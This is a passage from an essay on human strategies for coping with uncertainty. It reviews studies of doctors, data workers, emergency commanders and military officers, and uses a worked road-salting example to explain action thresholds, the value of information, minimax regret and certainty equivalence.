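The reviewers tended to acknowledge uncertainty first and reduce it afterwards. They considered a range of possible analyses, then used rules to choose among them. In RAWFS, by contrast, people first try to reduce their uncertainty and then weigh options. But part of the difference comes from a broader definition of acknowledgement, which here included writing down the scope of a question and holding weekly team meetings.

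The definition of suppression also changed. Kale, Kay and Hullman coded a decision as suppression only when a reviewer indicated that another analysis would have introduced less error. One Navy scientist measured pilots' blood oxygen with finger monitors because the more precise head-mounted ones would not fit under a helmet. This counted as suppression, even though the scientist knew about the extra error and planned to describe it in the report. Another reviewer left out research on anger, partly because there were only two studies and excluding them seemed "cleaner", and this counted as reduction. Under Lipshitz and Strauss's definitions, the two codes could reasonably be reversed.

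The reviewers' 9.2 per cent therefore does not confirm the 11.5 per cent found among the Israeli officers, although the figures are close. In 33 of the 44 cases, the reviewers' reasons were external constraints, such as a lack of time or information. In most of these cases, people knew they were compromising.

Comparisons of reduction are also unreliable. If assumption-based reasoning counts as reduction, the share is 47 per cent for the Israeli officers, 62 per cent for the evidence reviewers and 75 per cent for the police, leaving reflection-in-action out. But the first figure is a share of initial responses to a doubt, the second of decisions and the third of passages of talk. People have to speak to ask a colleague for information but can weigh two options in silence, so transcripts probably exaggerate reduction. A large part of a reviewer's job is applying rules, which also counts as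 reduction.

### Lists drawn up independently

Researchers who start with fixed categories can usually fit most of what they see into them, so studies that built their categories from their own material are more informative.

Han, Strout and colleagues (2021), in *How Physicians Manage Medical Uncertainty*, interviewed 22 doctors and trainees at one US teaching hospital. They define uncertainty as a conscious awareness of one's own ignorance. Their 16 strategies fall into four groups, according to what the doctor is trying to change:

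- **Ignorance:** ordering tests, trying a treatment, consulting colleagues or searching the medical literature.
- **Awareness of ignorance:** double-checking, paying less attention to what is unknown, letting go of it, expecting less certainty, or imposing some order, for instance with a risk-benefit analysis.
- **The doctor's own reaction:** enduring the discomfort, taking comfort in having been thorough, keeping feelings separate from analysis, remembering one's strengths, or forgiving oneself.
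- **Relationships:** sharing the doubt with colleagues or patients.

Han and colleagues describe the first two groups as mainly curative, because they aim to remove uncertainty, and the last two as mainly palliative, because they relieve its unpleasant effects. RAWFS includes almost no palliative strategies. One resident described ordering the necessary tests and then thinking about the patient all night. By Lipshitz and Strauss's definition, the coping ended when the doubt no longer delayed treatment.

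The physicians' list also distinguishes talking to a colleague to learn from talking to one for emotional support. One resident said these conversations were partly for learning but probably more for support, and admitted hoping the colleague would have done the same thing. The 1997 scheme would count such a conversation as reducing uncertainty, even if the resident learned nothing new about the patient.

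*How data workers cope with uncertainty* (Boukhelifa, Perrin and colleagues, 2017) studied 12 people from various fields who analyse data in their work but are not necessarily professional data scientists. They tried to minimise uncertainty, ignore it, understand it or exploit it. Their choice appeared to depend on the type and source of the uncertainty, as RAWFS would predict, but also on accepted practice in their field and the tools available to them. The Israeli officers all belonged to the same profession and army, so their reports were unlikely to reveal much about how accepted practice affects the choice.

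Borghouts, Gordon and colleagues (2019), in *Somewhere Around That Number*, applied these four goals to interviews with 11 spreadsheet users, including accountants, engineers and people who build forecasting models. The users mostly tried to understand or minimise uncertainty. When they used the spreadsheet as a notepad for comparing scenarios, they concentrated on understanding uncertainty. When they were exploring a particular dataset, they also tried to minimise it, for example by acquiring more data.

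"Exploiting" uncertainty often meant trying many different values in a model. An engineer working on a building plan found that increasing the proportion of glass by five per cent had little effect on overheating but a large effect on embodied energy, the energy needed to produce and assemble the building's materials. The engineer still did not know the final proportion of glass, but had learned which results it affected most. RAWFS has no separate category for finding out whether a doubt matters, although doing so can help people decide which doubts are worth reducing.

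A more recent study concerns uncertainty that comes from other people. In *Coping with Uncertainty in UX Design Practice*, Shukla, Bui and Parsons (2025) asked ten user experience (UX) designers working on digital products to keep a diary for four weeks, and then interviewed them. Each week, the designers described a situation in which the next step was unclear. One client had requested a change, received it and then changed direction again. On another project, nobody knew who had the authority to approve the team's work.

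More information about users would not have settled who had that authority. Shukla and colleagues found that the designers responded by negotiating, managing expectations, improvising and reframing the problem. Lipshitz and Strauss's review of earlier research mentions something close to this, organisations that control uncertainty through contracts and takeovers, but their twelve tactics for coding the officers' reports include nothing similar. Perhaps officers need such responses less, because their orders already settle many questions of authority.

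The table below compares these lists with the 1997 classification. The matches are approximate.

| Study | People | Overlap with RAWFS | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 22 doctors and trainees | Reducing ignorance; weighing risks and benefits; ignoring some doubts | Living with doubt that remains, alone or with others' support |
| Boukhelifa and colleagues | 12 data workers | Minimising and ignoring uncertainty | Understanding uncertainty and making use of it |
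| Shukla and colleagues | 10 designers | Changing course as the situation becomes clearer | Negotiating with the people who cause the uncertainty |

Neither the doctors' list nor the data workers' list has a separate category for forestalling, although doctors do it. One emergency physician described telling patients with unexplained abdominal pain to try antacids, see a specialist and come back if they got worse. Han and colleagues used this as an example of trying a treatment. Lipshitz and Strauss might have counted the instruction to come back as forestalling, because it prepares for a bad outcome.

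The independent lists support the claim that people do much more about uncertainty than look for information. They give less support to the division into five strategies, because different researchers drew the boundaries in different places, depending partly on whether they were interested in decisions, feelings or data.

### Is suppression really rare?

Suppression was the least common strategy in all three studies that counted it, and made up only about 2 per cent of the instances among the police. The newer counts are probably too low, like those from the Israeli officers' reports. Kale, Kay and Hullman suspected that reviewers did not always recognise or admit that they had chosen an analysis with more error than the alternatives. A police officer who silently ignored a doubt would leave nothing in the transcript to code.

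One of the few cases of suppression in the police transcript involved a "reality check", in which negotiators would tell the hostage takers the consequences of their actions. The commander asked the coordinator why they should do this if the odds were only 50–50. The coordinator shrugged and said it was just an option. Van den Heuvel and colleagues noted that other team members often challenged attempts at suppression, which may have kept them rare. If so, their result may not apply to people who decide alone.

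In the spreadsheet study, the amount of suppression found depends on how strategies are labelled. According to Borghouts and colleagues' overview of strategies, only three of the 11 users ignored or removed uncertain data, and they did so only with errors, missing values or data they could not trace. None ignored the uncertainty in an estimate. However, the researchers classified replacing an estimate with a single fixed value as minimising uncertainty. This may be a reasonable simplification, but another coder could call it suppression, because the spreadsheet then shows a definite number although the user has learned nothing new.

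The doctors talked more freely about setting doubts aside, perhaps because the interviewers asked how they managed uncertainty rather than whether they suppressed it. One medical student tried not to dwell on decisions that could no longer be changed. An emergency physician concentrated on what the patient needed over the next six hours, even if the final diagnosis was unknown. Han and colleagues define uncertainty as awareness of ignorance, so they treat paying less attention to ignorance as a way of curing uncertainty. Lipshitz and Strauss would more likely call it suppression.

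Some of this ignoring is harmless because the uncertainty doesn't affect what the person should do next. *Eliciting strategies and tasks in uncertainty-aware data analytics*, a companion paper on the same 12 data workers, reports that they ignored known uncertainties only when these were irrelevant to their tasks. That finding comes from interviews and from sessions in which the workers thought aloud while demonstrating their analyses, so it cannot cover uncertainties they had failed to notice or wrongly thought irrelevant. Han and colleagues similarly say of their own study that interviews miss strategies people use unconsciously, so researchers also need to watch what people do.

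### Which strategies lead to better decisions?

None of these studies measured whether one strategy produced better decisions than another. The interviews with evidence reviewers did not test whether acknowledging more uncertainty made a review more accurate. Han and colleagues say that their list is descriptive and does not settle how doctors ought to manage uncertainty. Even if every study had found the same strategies in the same proportions, people in all these settings could share the same bad habits.

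Nicola Power, one of the three researchers on the hostage study, nevertheless wrote in an article that the findings suggested training emergency responders in which strategy to use at each phase. This goes beyond the evidence, since the study recorded what two teams did and both succeeded. In the same article, written for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Power acknowledged that research in this area has been largely exploratory and that researchers need to test their recommendations.

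One example comes from the British fire service, where Sabrina Cohen-Hatton and Rob Honey found that firefighters often went straight from assessing a situation to acting, without explicitly forming a plan. They devised "decision controls", which prompt firefighters to think about what an action is meant to achieve, and tested them in a second study. The training increased planning without delaying action, and the fire service adopted it. This is better evidence than a count of strategies because the researchers changed how people decided and measured the effect on planning and speed, although they didn't measure how well firefighters handled the fires.

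## When should uncertainty be reduced, and when prepared for?

One way to judge the strategies is to compare their costs in an invented case. Suppose a highways manager has to decide one afternoon whether to salt a road. Salting costs 1,000 and prevents all damage. If the road freezes untreated, accidents and delays cost 6,000. The chance of a freeze is 30 per cent. Psychologists have used similar salting decisions in experiments on weather forecasts.

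Beach and Lipshitz's objection to using expected values for one-off decisions matters less here, because the manager faces much the same choice all winter.

### The action threshold

Salting costs 1,000 whatever the weather. Doing nothing costs 6,000 if the road freezes and nothing if it doesn't, so its expected cost is

0.3 × 6,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 1,800

The manager should therefore salt the road, even though it will probably not freeze. Someone who treated the most likely outcome as certain would leave it unsalted and pay 800 more on average.

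The action threshold is the probability of a bad outcome above which taking a precaution costs less on average than going without. The two expected costs are equal at the threshold, so it is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. Salting costs 1,000 and prevents a loss of 6,000 if there is a freeze, so the threshold is 1/6, or about 17 per cent. If salt prevented only half the damage, the threshold would rise to 1,000/3,000, or one in three, and the manager would do slightly better by not salting when the chance of a freeze was 30 per cent.

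The manager only needs to know whether the probability of a freeze is above or below the threshold. If one forecaster puts it at 25 per cent and another at 60, both forecasts lead to the same action, so the manager gains nothing by finding out who is right.

### What is it worth to know more?

The value of information is how much the expected result improves if a person can learn something before choosing. If a perfect forecast arrives in time to salt, the manager will salt only on the 30 per cent of occasions when it predicts a freeze, which costs 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 on average. Without the forecast, the best choice costs 1,000, so the forecast is worth 700.

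Its value depends on how likely a freeze seemed beforehand:

| Chance of a freeze | Best choice without a forecast | Expected cost | Expected cost with a perfect forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Do nothing | 120 | 20 | 100 |
| 10% | Do nothing | 600 | 100 | 500 |
| 1/6 | Either | 1,000 | 167 | 833 |
| 30% | Salt | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| 50% | Salt | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
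| 90% | Salt | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

The forecast is worth most at the action threshold, where the manager has least reason to prefer one action to the other, rather than at 50 per cent, where the weather is hardest to guess.

Real forecasts are imperfect, and some are worth nothing. If a forecast will change the chance of a freeze from 30 per cent to either 20 or 40, with equal probability, the manager will salt in either case, because both figures are above the threshold. A sharper forecast that leads to either 10 or 50 per cent, again with equal probability, is worth 200. At 10 per cent the manager can do nothing, at an expected cost of 600, so the average cost falls from 1,000 to (600 + 1,000)/2 = 800.

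Waiting for information also has a cost. If the perfect forecast comes at midnight and keeping the drivers at work until then costs 800, the total is 300 + 800 = 1,100, and the manager would do better to salt in the afternoon. Ice may also form before the forecast arrives. If q is the chance that a freeze, when there is one, comes too early for the manager to respond, the expected cost of waiting is

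0.3 × [(1 − q) × 1,000 + q × 6,000] = 300 + 1,500q

This is less than the cost of salting at once only if q is below about 47 per cent. Even perfect information is not worth waiting for if it will probably come too late.

### Preparing for a freeze

The manager could also forestall by keeping a crew on standby for 200. If the road freezes, the crew treats it late, which costs another 1,200, and 500 of damage occurs before they finish. The options now look like this:

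| Option | Cost if it freezes | Cost if it does not | Expected cost at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt now | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Do nothing | 6,000 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Standby crew | 1,900 | 200 | 710 |

The standby crew is the cheapest option on average, though not on nights when the road freezes. Because preparation partly substitutes for knowledge, the crew also makes a perfect forecast less valuable. The forecast would still bring the expected cost down to 300, but from 710 instead of 1,000, so it is now worth only 410.

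The crew also makes the exact probability less important, because it is the cheapest option whenever the chance of a freeze is between about 5 and 47 per cent. A manager who knew only that the chance was between 10 and 40 per cent could choose the crew without a better estimate.

Preparation can also make information more useful, since a midnight forecast doesn't help if every driver has gone home. But forestalling works only if people can still prevent much of the harm after trouble starts. If late treatment left 4,000 of damage instead of 500, the expected cost of standby would be 200 + 0.3 × 5,200 = 1,760, and the manager should salt.

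Many professions prepare in ways that do not depend on a precise forecast. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) lists more than 110 strategies, each used in at least two fields. The project grew out of interviews with experts in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering, who relied on similar methods, such as several layers of defence. Structural strategies build protection into a system in advance, for example with a part designed to break before a more important one does. Reactive strategies, such as an incident response unit, help people detect trouble or respond to it quickly.

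Gutfraind argues that such strategies are especially helpful when probabilities are hard to estimate or resources are scarce. Their use in several fields suggests that practitioners find them worthwhile, but it does not show how well they work or whether they are worth their cost. The manager still needs figures like those in the table to know whether a standby crew is worth 200.

### Choosing without a probability

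If the manager has no basis for estimating probabilities, one rule that doesn't need them is minimax regret, which compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. If the road freezes, the best choice is to salt, which costs 1,000. The standby crew costs 1,900, so its regret is 900. If the road does not freeze, the best choice is to do nothing, so each option's regret is its cost.

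| Option | Regret if it freezes | Regret if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt now | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Do nothing | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Standby crew | 900 | 200 | 900 |

Minimax regret selects the standby crew because its largest regret is smaller than that of any other option. Maxmin would select salting, because its worst outcome costs the least, at 1,000. Minimax regret is less cautious because it also counts money wasted on a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary.

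One objection is that the rule ignores probabilities even when people have some idea of them. It favours the standby crew on a mild autumn night with a 1 per cent chance of ice, even though the crew would cost 217 on average and doing nothing 60. It also favours the crew when a freeze is 99 per cent certain, although the crew would then cost almost twice as much as salting.

The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose a supplier offers a premium de-icer that works as well as salt. It costs 1,500, and the regional government refunds 700 if the night turns out to be freezing. The lowest possible cost in a freeze is now 800, so the standby crew's largest regret rises to 1,100, while that of salting is still 1,000. The de-icer's largest regret is 1,500, so the manager rejects it. But the offer has changed the recommended choice from the standby crew to salting, although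 neither option has changed.

Deciding which possibilities to include is also difficult. If the manager adds the possibility that the crew's lorry will not start on a freezing night, the standby option could cost 6,200, with a regret of 5,200. A manager following the rule would then choose salting, however reliable the lorry is. If the manager used probabilities instead, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breakdown would add only about 1 to the expected cost of standby.

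Minimax regret is therefore most useful when people can list the serious possibilities and their costs but cannot say how likely they are. A manager who has even a rough range for the probability can often do better by checking which option costs least across that range.

### Assumptions that can be overturned

Someone who lacks a probability can also make an assumption and proceed. To keep this from becoming suppression, the person can decide in advance when to give the assumption up:

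1. **State the assumption.** Cloud will keep the road above freezing tonight.
2. **Say what would overturn it.** The sky clears by ten o'clock, or the road sensor shows less than one degree.
3. **Say what then changes.** The crew salts immediately.

Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, taught a version of this to military officers. Their method, STEP, came partly from interviews about nine incidents in which naval officers had to decide whether to engage a ship or aircraft whose intentions they did not know. Officers using it build a *story* around their current assessment, *test* it against what they know, *evaluate* how believable it is, and *plan* for the possibility that it is wrong.

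In one of the incidents, an aircraft appeared on radar near an American ship in the Gulf of Sidra, flew towards it without answering the radio, and then began to circle. The tactical action officer suspected an attack, but could explain the circling only by supposing that the plane's radar had broken. The captain thought it was a friendly plane with a broken radio, making a poor attempt at the triangular course that identifies a returning aircraft. Both explanations assumed faulty equipment, but a hostile pilot without radar was unlikely to circle in plain view. The captain accepted the friendly explanation, which turned out to be correct, but readied the ship's weapons in case he was wrong.

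The course also includes an exercise for finding hidden assumptions. Officers imagine learning from an infallible crystal ball that their conclusion is wrong, and they have to explain the evidence another way. They then imagine learning that this explanation is also wrong, and have to find another. In the case of the Libyan airliner, the Israelis would have had to explain why a harmless plane would lower its wheels and then turn away, and one possible explanation was that the crew was lost.

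Cohen and colleagues tested the course in two studies. In one, 40 naval officers received 90 minutes of training and 20 others served as a control group. In the other, 35 officers from several services trained over two weeks, with no control group. The officers watched simulated encounters at sea, which paused three times for questions about the intentions of a particular ship or aircraft.

In the first study, trained officers identified an average of 1.4 pieces of evidence against an assessment at each pause, compared with 0.9 in the control group. They were twice as likely to make contingency plans for engaging (13 per cent against 6). In one of the two test scenarios, 77 per cent of the trained officers agreed with an expert's assessment, compared with 43 per cent of the controls. In the second study, agreement rose from 60 to 81 per cent in one scenario, though the improvement was statistically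 reliable at only one pause. In each study's other scenario, training made no difference to accuracy.

These two studies are some evidence that people can learn to question their assumptions without becoming less accurate, and that they sometimes become more accurate. Accuracy here meant agreement with one expert, the retired officer who had designed the scenarios. The second study had no control group, so practice could also explain the improvement. The officers answered questions during pauses and could not act, so neither study shows whether the method helps when thinking takes time away from responding.

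Organisations can apply the same idea to plans they have already made. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, described such a method, developed at the research organisation RAND, in a report for the US Army. It starts with a list of the plan's assumptions and selects those that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan depends on them, and vulnerable to future events. Planners then look for three things:

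- signposts, which warn that an assumption is failing
- shaping actions, which make it more likely to hold
- hedging actions, which prepare for its failure

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, booking a table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case your own breaks down is a hedging action. For the road, servicing the lorry would be a shaping action, and keeping a crew on standby would be a hedging action.

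Dewar admits it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented. His examples mostly show that it can uncover assumptions. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to assume continued economic growth. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had fully considered one, so it was less surprised but not entirely prepared.

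### Searching for useless information

If information is free and arrives in time, someone who follows expected value can never lose by getting it, because they can ignore whatever doesn't affect the decision. In practice, people may not ignore it. In *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, Bastardi and Shafir (1998) studied what happens when people wait for facts that should not change their choice.

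Information is called instrumental only if it can change the decision. Someone who will go fishing in any weather may like to hear the forecast, but it is not instrumental. Savage described a businessman considering whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He finds that he would buy whether the Republican or the Democrat won, so he has no reason to wait for the result. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.

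In each experiment, one group knew a particular fact from the start. The other group could choose immediately or wait to find out, and everyone who waited learned that same fact. In one experiment, students considered taking an interesting course. The first group knew that a less popular professor would teach it, while the second was told that the teacher might be either this professor or an excellent one. The last column below includes people who chose without waiting.

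| Decision | Number of people | Choice measured | Knew the fact from the start | Waited, if they did not know | Final result in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University course | 289 | Register | 82% | 56% | 71% |
| College admission | 539 | Accept the applicant | 57% | 74% | 46% |
| Mortgage | 233 | Approve the loan | 29% | 75% | 56% |
| CD player | 202 | Buy it | 91% | 69% | 55% |
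| Raffle for a tape player | 45 | Enter | 57% | 32% | 23% |
| Dividing $10 | 133 | Accept an offer of $2 | 80% | 43% | 65% |

In one group of students, 82 per cent would take a course with the less popular professor, and in another group, all would take it with the excellent one. Fewer than a fifth therefore had a reason to wait until they knew who would teach it, but more than half waited. Many of those who waited turned the course down when they learned it would be the less popular professor, although most students who knew this from the start accepted it.

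The mortgage study shows most clearly how waiting affected the choice. Participants played a loan officer whose applicant had an unpaid debt of $5,000. Of those who had waited to learn whether the debt was $5,000 or $25,000, 72 per cent approved the loan, compared with 29 per cent of those who had waited to learn whether it was $5,000 or $1,000. The same debt was good news to the first group and bad news to the second. Bastardi and Shafir suggest that people who have waited for a fact pay more attention to it and assume that it ought to affect their decision.

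Another possible explanation is that mentioning the uncertainty made participants think it mattered. To test this, the researchers told another group that the cost of repairing their amplifier had been uncertain but was now known to be $90, then asked whether they would buy the CD player. In this group, 75 per cent bought it, compared with 91 per cent of those who simply knew the cost and 55 per cent of those who could choose to wait. Mentioning the uncertainty therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

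Princeton University reports a similar result from Shafir's work with dialysis nurses. Of the nurses who had first decided to be tested for compatibility, 65 per cent were willing to donate a kidney to a relative, compared with 44 per cent of those who knew from the start that they were compatible.

These results are better evidence that people seek useless information than that doing so harms them much. In most of Bastardi and Shafir's experiments, the choices were hypothetical and participants lost nothing by waiting. The raffle and the division of $10 involved real choices, but the raffle had only 45 participants. The question of whether a loan officer should approve the mortgage also had no correct answer, so the experiments show that people chose inconsistently but not which choice was worse.

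In the salting example, however, the same habit would be a mistake. Suppose the manager has no standby crew and waits for the forecast that will give either 20 or 40 per cent. The forecast is 20 per cent, which seems reassuring, so the manager decides not to salt. This raises the expected cost from 1,000 to 1,200, because 20 per cent is still above the action threshold.

### Emergency commanders and the case for delay

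Waiting can do far more harm in an emergency. In *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison interviewed 31 commanders from the police, fire and ambulance services in north-west England. The commanders had served for 24 years on average, and each described a difficult decision whose serious consequences would have been very hard to reverse. The incidents included riots, chemical leaks and collapsed buildings, and the interviews averaged about 100 minutes.

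The commanders wanted to save lives but also to prevent further harm, including harm to their own staff. They could imagine something going badly wrong whether they acted or not, and some went over the same possibilities repeatedly without deciding. Power and Alison call this decision inertia. It differs from avoiding a decision because the person keeps working on the problem. Their later paper, *Decision Inertia in Critical Incidents* (2019), describes people looping between assessing the situation and considering options until they lose the chance to act. The police in the hostage exercise looped in a similar way but still resolved the incident in time.

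Missing information was one cause of uncertainty. A police officer told the interviewers that "without information we can't make a decision". Another had learned to manage without it, saying "I've never been to an incident where I felt I've had enough information". Commanders also had longer-term worries that more information about a fire would not have removed, including legal action, public criticism and their relationships with colleagues.

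The study describes in detail how experienced people get stuck, but not how often. The researchers chose not to count how many commanders mentioned each problem, because they had not asked everyone the same questions. They had also asked about especially difficult decisions, which the commanders described from memory. The study also did not measure the value of further thought, so it cannot show how much of the deliberation was redundant.

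The damage from delay is clearer in some real disasters. The University of Liverpool's *How to overcome decision inertia in a crisis* (2019) discusses the Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people. Officials had to weigh the risk of residents dying in their flats against the risk of them dying on the way out, and in hindsight took too long to tell them to leave. The fire engulfed the 24-storey building in less than four hours. But people notice and remember delays that end in disaster much more than delays that prevent one.

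One of the naval incidents Cohen and colleagues describe is an example. An aircraft approached an American cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low and not responding to electronic identification requests. This suggested an attack, but the plane was flying slowly. The officer responsible for air defence considered several explanations for why a hostile plane might behave like this and found none convincing. He held fire and warned the aircraft by directing fire-control radar at it. It immediately switched on its transponder and identified itself as friendly.

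Cohen and colleagues taught officers to delay only if the risk of waiting is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or problematic. Otherwise they should probably act at once. This is like comparing the value of a forecast with what is lost by waiting for it, but it does not require numbers. Experienced officers also looked for ways to gain time. Less experienced officers were ready to shoot as soon as their ship came within the stated range of the enemy's weapons, while more experienced ones considered the range at which that enemy had actually fired in the past and what it would have to do before firing.

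A deadline can stop a sensible delay from turning into inertia. In a simulated plane crash over a city, Alison, Power and colleagues (2015), in *Decision inertia*, found that inertia occurred when goals were unclear, several teams were involved and decisions had no deadline. *The Psychologist* therefore suggested that artificial deadlines might help emergency services, though too much time pressure can also make decisions harder. The highways manager could wait for the ten o'clock forecast but arrange for the lorries to leave at ten if it predicts ice or has not arrived.

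## When does ignoring uncertainty do harm?

Treating the most likely outcome as certain makes a decision easy. It does harm only if the person would have chosen differently, and better, after considering the other outcomes. The expected harm is the average difference between the results of the two choices. Morgan and Henrion (2012), in *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know*, call this the expected value of including uncertainty.

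### The cost on a winter road

For the highways manager, salting costs 1,000 and an untreated freeze costs 6,000, so the action threshold is 1/6. Suppose there is no standby crew and the manager acts on whichever outcome is likelier. They then leave the road unsalted whenever the chance of a freeze, p, is below 50 per cent. Between 1/6 and 50 per cent this is the wrong choice, and on average it costs an extra

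6,000p − 1,000

The last column of the table repeats the value of a perfect forecast to a manager who uses the probabilities correctly.

| Chance of a freeze | Acting on the likelier outcome | Best choice | Cost of ignoring uncertainty | Value of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Do nothing | Do nothing | 0 | 500 |
| 1/6 | Do nothing | Either | 0 | 833 |
| 30% | Do nothing | Salt | 800 | 700 |
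| 49% | Do nothing | Salt | 1,940 | 510 |
| 51% | Salt | Salt | 0 | 490 |
| 90% | Salt | Salt | 0 | 100 |

The last two columns measure different things. A perfect forecast is worth most when the chance of a freeze is 1/6, but ignoring the uncertainty costs nothing at that probability. Ignoring it costs most when the chance is just under 50 per cent, where the manager loses nearly 2,000 by treating a freeze as impossible.

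A forecast given as a single value can hide the risk of ice. Suppose the forecast low is 1 degree and forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The chance of a temperature below zero is then about 31 per cent, but a manager who takes the forecast literally will expect no ice.

Ignoring uncertainty does even more harm when people could have prepared for several outcomes. At a 30 per cent chance of a freeze, the standby crew costs 710 on average and doing nothing costs 1,800, so the loss rises from 800 to 1,090. A manager who was sure of the weather would never pay for the crew, because salting is cheaper if it freezes and doing nothing is cheaper if it stays mild.

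### When one number is enough

In some decisions, the best choice depends only on the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the manager has to order salt for the winter, and the roads will need 20, 50 or 110 tonnes, each equally likely. The mean is 60. If the loss is the square of the error, the expected loss from ordering *a* tonnes is

E[(X − a)²] = Var(X) + (E[X] − a)²

Here X is the amount needed, E[X] is its mean, and Var(X) is its variance, a measure of spread. The order does not affect the variance, and the other term is zero when the manager orders 60 tonnes, so that is the best order. It would still be the best order if the possible needs were 59, 60 and 61. Ignoring the spread therefore does no harm, although a wide spread is still bad for the manager. The expected loss is 1,400 with the first set of needs and less than 1 with the second.

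The economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil extended this result, known as certainty equivalence, to a series of decisions. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) showed that, under certain conditions, planners can find the best first step by replacing every uncertain quantity with its mean. QuantEcon's lecture *Certainty Equivalence* explains that the result holds when losses are quadratic and the situation responds linearly to what the planner does. The planner can then solve the problem as if the future were known, then substitute the best forecasts for the unknown values.

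Simon's interest was practical, because he and his colleagues were working out production and stock rules for a paint factory under a US Navy contract. Quadratic costs kept the calculations manageable.

With most real losses, the mean can be the wrong amount to plan for. Suppose each leftover tonne of salt costs 10 to store, while each missing tonne costs an extra 90 to buy in a hurry. The manager should keep adding to the order as long as the chance of needing another tonne is above 10/(10 + 90), or 10 per cent. The chance of needing the 110th tonne is one in three, so the best order is 110, at an expected cost of 500. Ordering the mean of 60 would cost 1,667 on average. Even if a leftover tonne and a missing tonne both cost 10, the best order is the median, 50, rather than the mean.

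Certainty equivalence also fails when people are unsure how strongly their own action will work. Suppose a government wants to raise spending in the economy by 100, and each unit of stimulus will raise it by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. If the government considers only the average effect of 1, it will choose a stimulus of 100, which gives an expected squared-error loss of 2,500. A stimulus of 80 reduces this loss to 2,000, the lowest possible. The smaller stimulus is better because a larger one magnifies any error in the expected effect.

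The mean can be a particularly poor guide when a rare outcome is extreme. Another set of lecture notes, also called *Certainty equivalence*, gives an example in which a quantity is almost always −1 but very occasionally enormous, so its mean is 0. Acting as if the quantity were equal to its mean leads to nearly three times the loss of the best choice.

People may also doubt the model that produces their forecasts. Hansen and Sargent found in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* that in quadratic problems this doubt changes only the forecasting step. The planner can still begin by solving the problem as if the future were known.

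### How much does it cost in practice?

Engineers and economists estimate the cost of ignoring uncertainty when they plan large investments. Riepin, Möbius and Müsgens (2020), in *Modelling uncertainty in coupled electricity and gas systems*, describe the usual method:

1. Replace each uncertain input, such as the price of gas, with its mean, and find the best investment plan.
2. Keep that plan fixed and calculate its average cost across all the scenarios.
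3. Subtract the average cost of the plan that does best across the scenarios.

They also try replacing the mean with a single scenario, because a planner might believe in that one. They explain that planners often leave uncertainty out because models that include it are hard to build and take a lot of computation to run.

Averages are especially misleading about floods. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) found that planning for the average flood depth led to substantial underinvestment in protecting healthcare buildings. This could happen because the average is much shallower than a severe flood. A one in ten chance of two metres of water averages out at 20 centimetres, which a raised doorstep might keep out.

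*Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar problem with treating likely events as certain when planning power lines for data centres that may never open. In one setting, five data centres each have an 80 per cent chance of going ahead and two each have a 10 per cent chance. A planner could build for all seven, or only for those above a cut-off probability. But if the projects are independent, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one of the two unlikely ones will go ahead. Planning with the probabilities had the lowest average cost, needed much less investment than building for every data centre, and left much less demand unmet than using a cut-off. This comparison assumed that the planner knew the true probabilities.

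Ignoring errors in day-to-day forecasts can also raise costs. Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Power System Planning via Gradient Descent*, compared a standard planning model, which assumes perfect knowledge of wind and solar output, with one that allows for forecast errors. The second model's plans cost less in total.

Some estimates of the harm are very large. *Optimal power expansion planning under uncertainty in sub-Saharan Africa* (2026) estimated that adaptive planning would save about $362 billion in Ethiopia and $80 billion in Zimbabwe, compared with a plan fixed at the outset. The Ethiopian figure is about 27 times the system's resource cost when the model includes no uncertainty ($13.39 billion), mainly because the fixed plan leads to power shortages, which are assigned a high cost. According to the study, it should not be read as a forecast of real savings.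 The comparison also combines two mistakes, ignoring uncertainty at the start and failing to adapt later, but planners who make the first can still build another power station if demand turns out higher than expected.

### Denial, avoidance and going through the motions

People ignore uncertainty in several ways, which the calculations above treat as one. In denial, they dismiss or distort unwelcome information they already have. Lipshitz and Strauss cite the example of the Pollyanna effect, a false sense of security from believing "this cannot happen to me". Others adjust their beliefs to fit a decision, so that the chosen option looks safer than the evidence suggests.

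People sometimes avoid getting information in the first place. *Information Avoidance*, a 2017 review by Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein, defines this avoidance as active when people know the information is available and would decline it even if it were free. Some people at risk of Huntington's disease choose not to take the genetic test, and some investors check their portfolios less often when markets fall. They may want to avoid distress, or to keep an excuse for what they were going to do anyway.

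People can avoid information without suppressing uncertainty. A person who declines the Huntington's test may be well aware of the risk and plan their career and savings around it. Declining the test makes their decisions worse only by the value of the information, which is zero if no result would change what they do. Avoidance can also help people who would otherwise misuse what they learn, like the loan officers in Bastardi and Shafir's experiments, whose decisions depended on whether they had waited for a fact.

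Organisations that follow procedures only as a formality may still collect plenty of information, as the National Coal Board did for its annual statistics. Lipshitz and Strauss connect Devons's account of the Board with research by Martha Feldman and James March, who found that organisations often process information for symbolic reasons. A report can show that managers are responsible, or help a divided board agree, even if nobody uses it to decide what to do.

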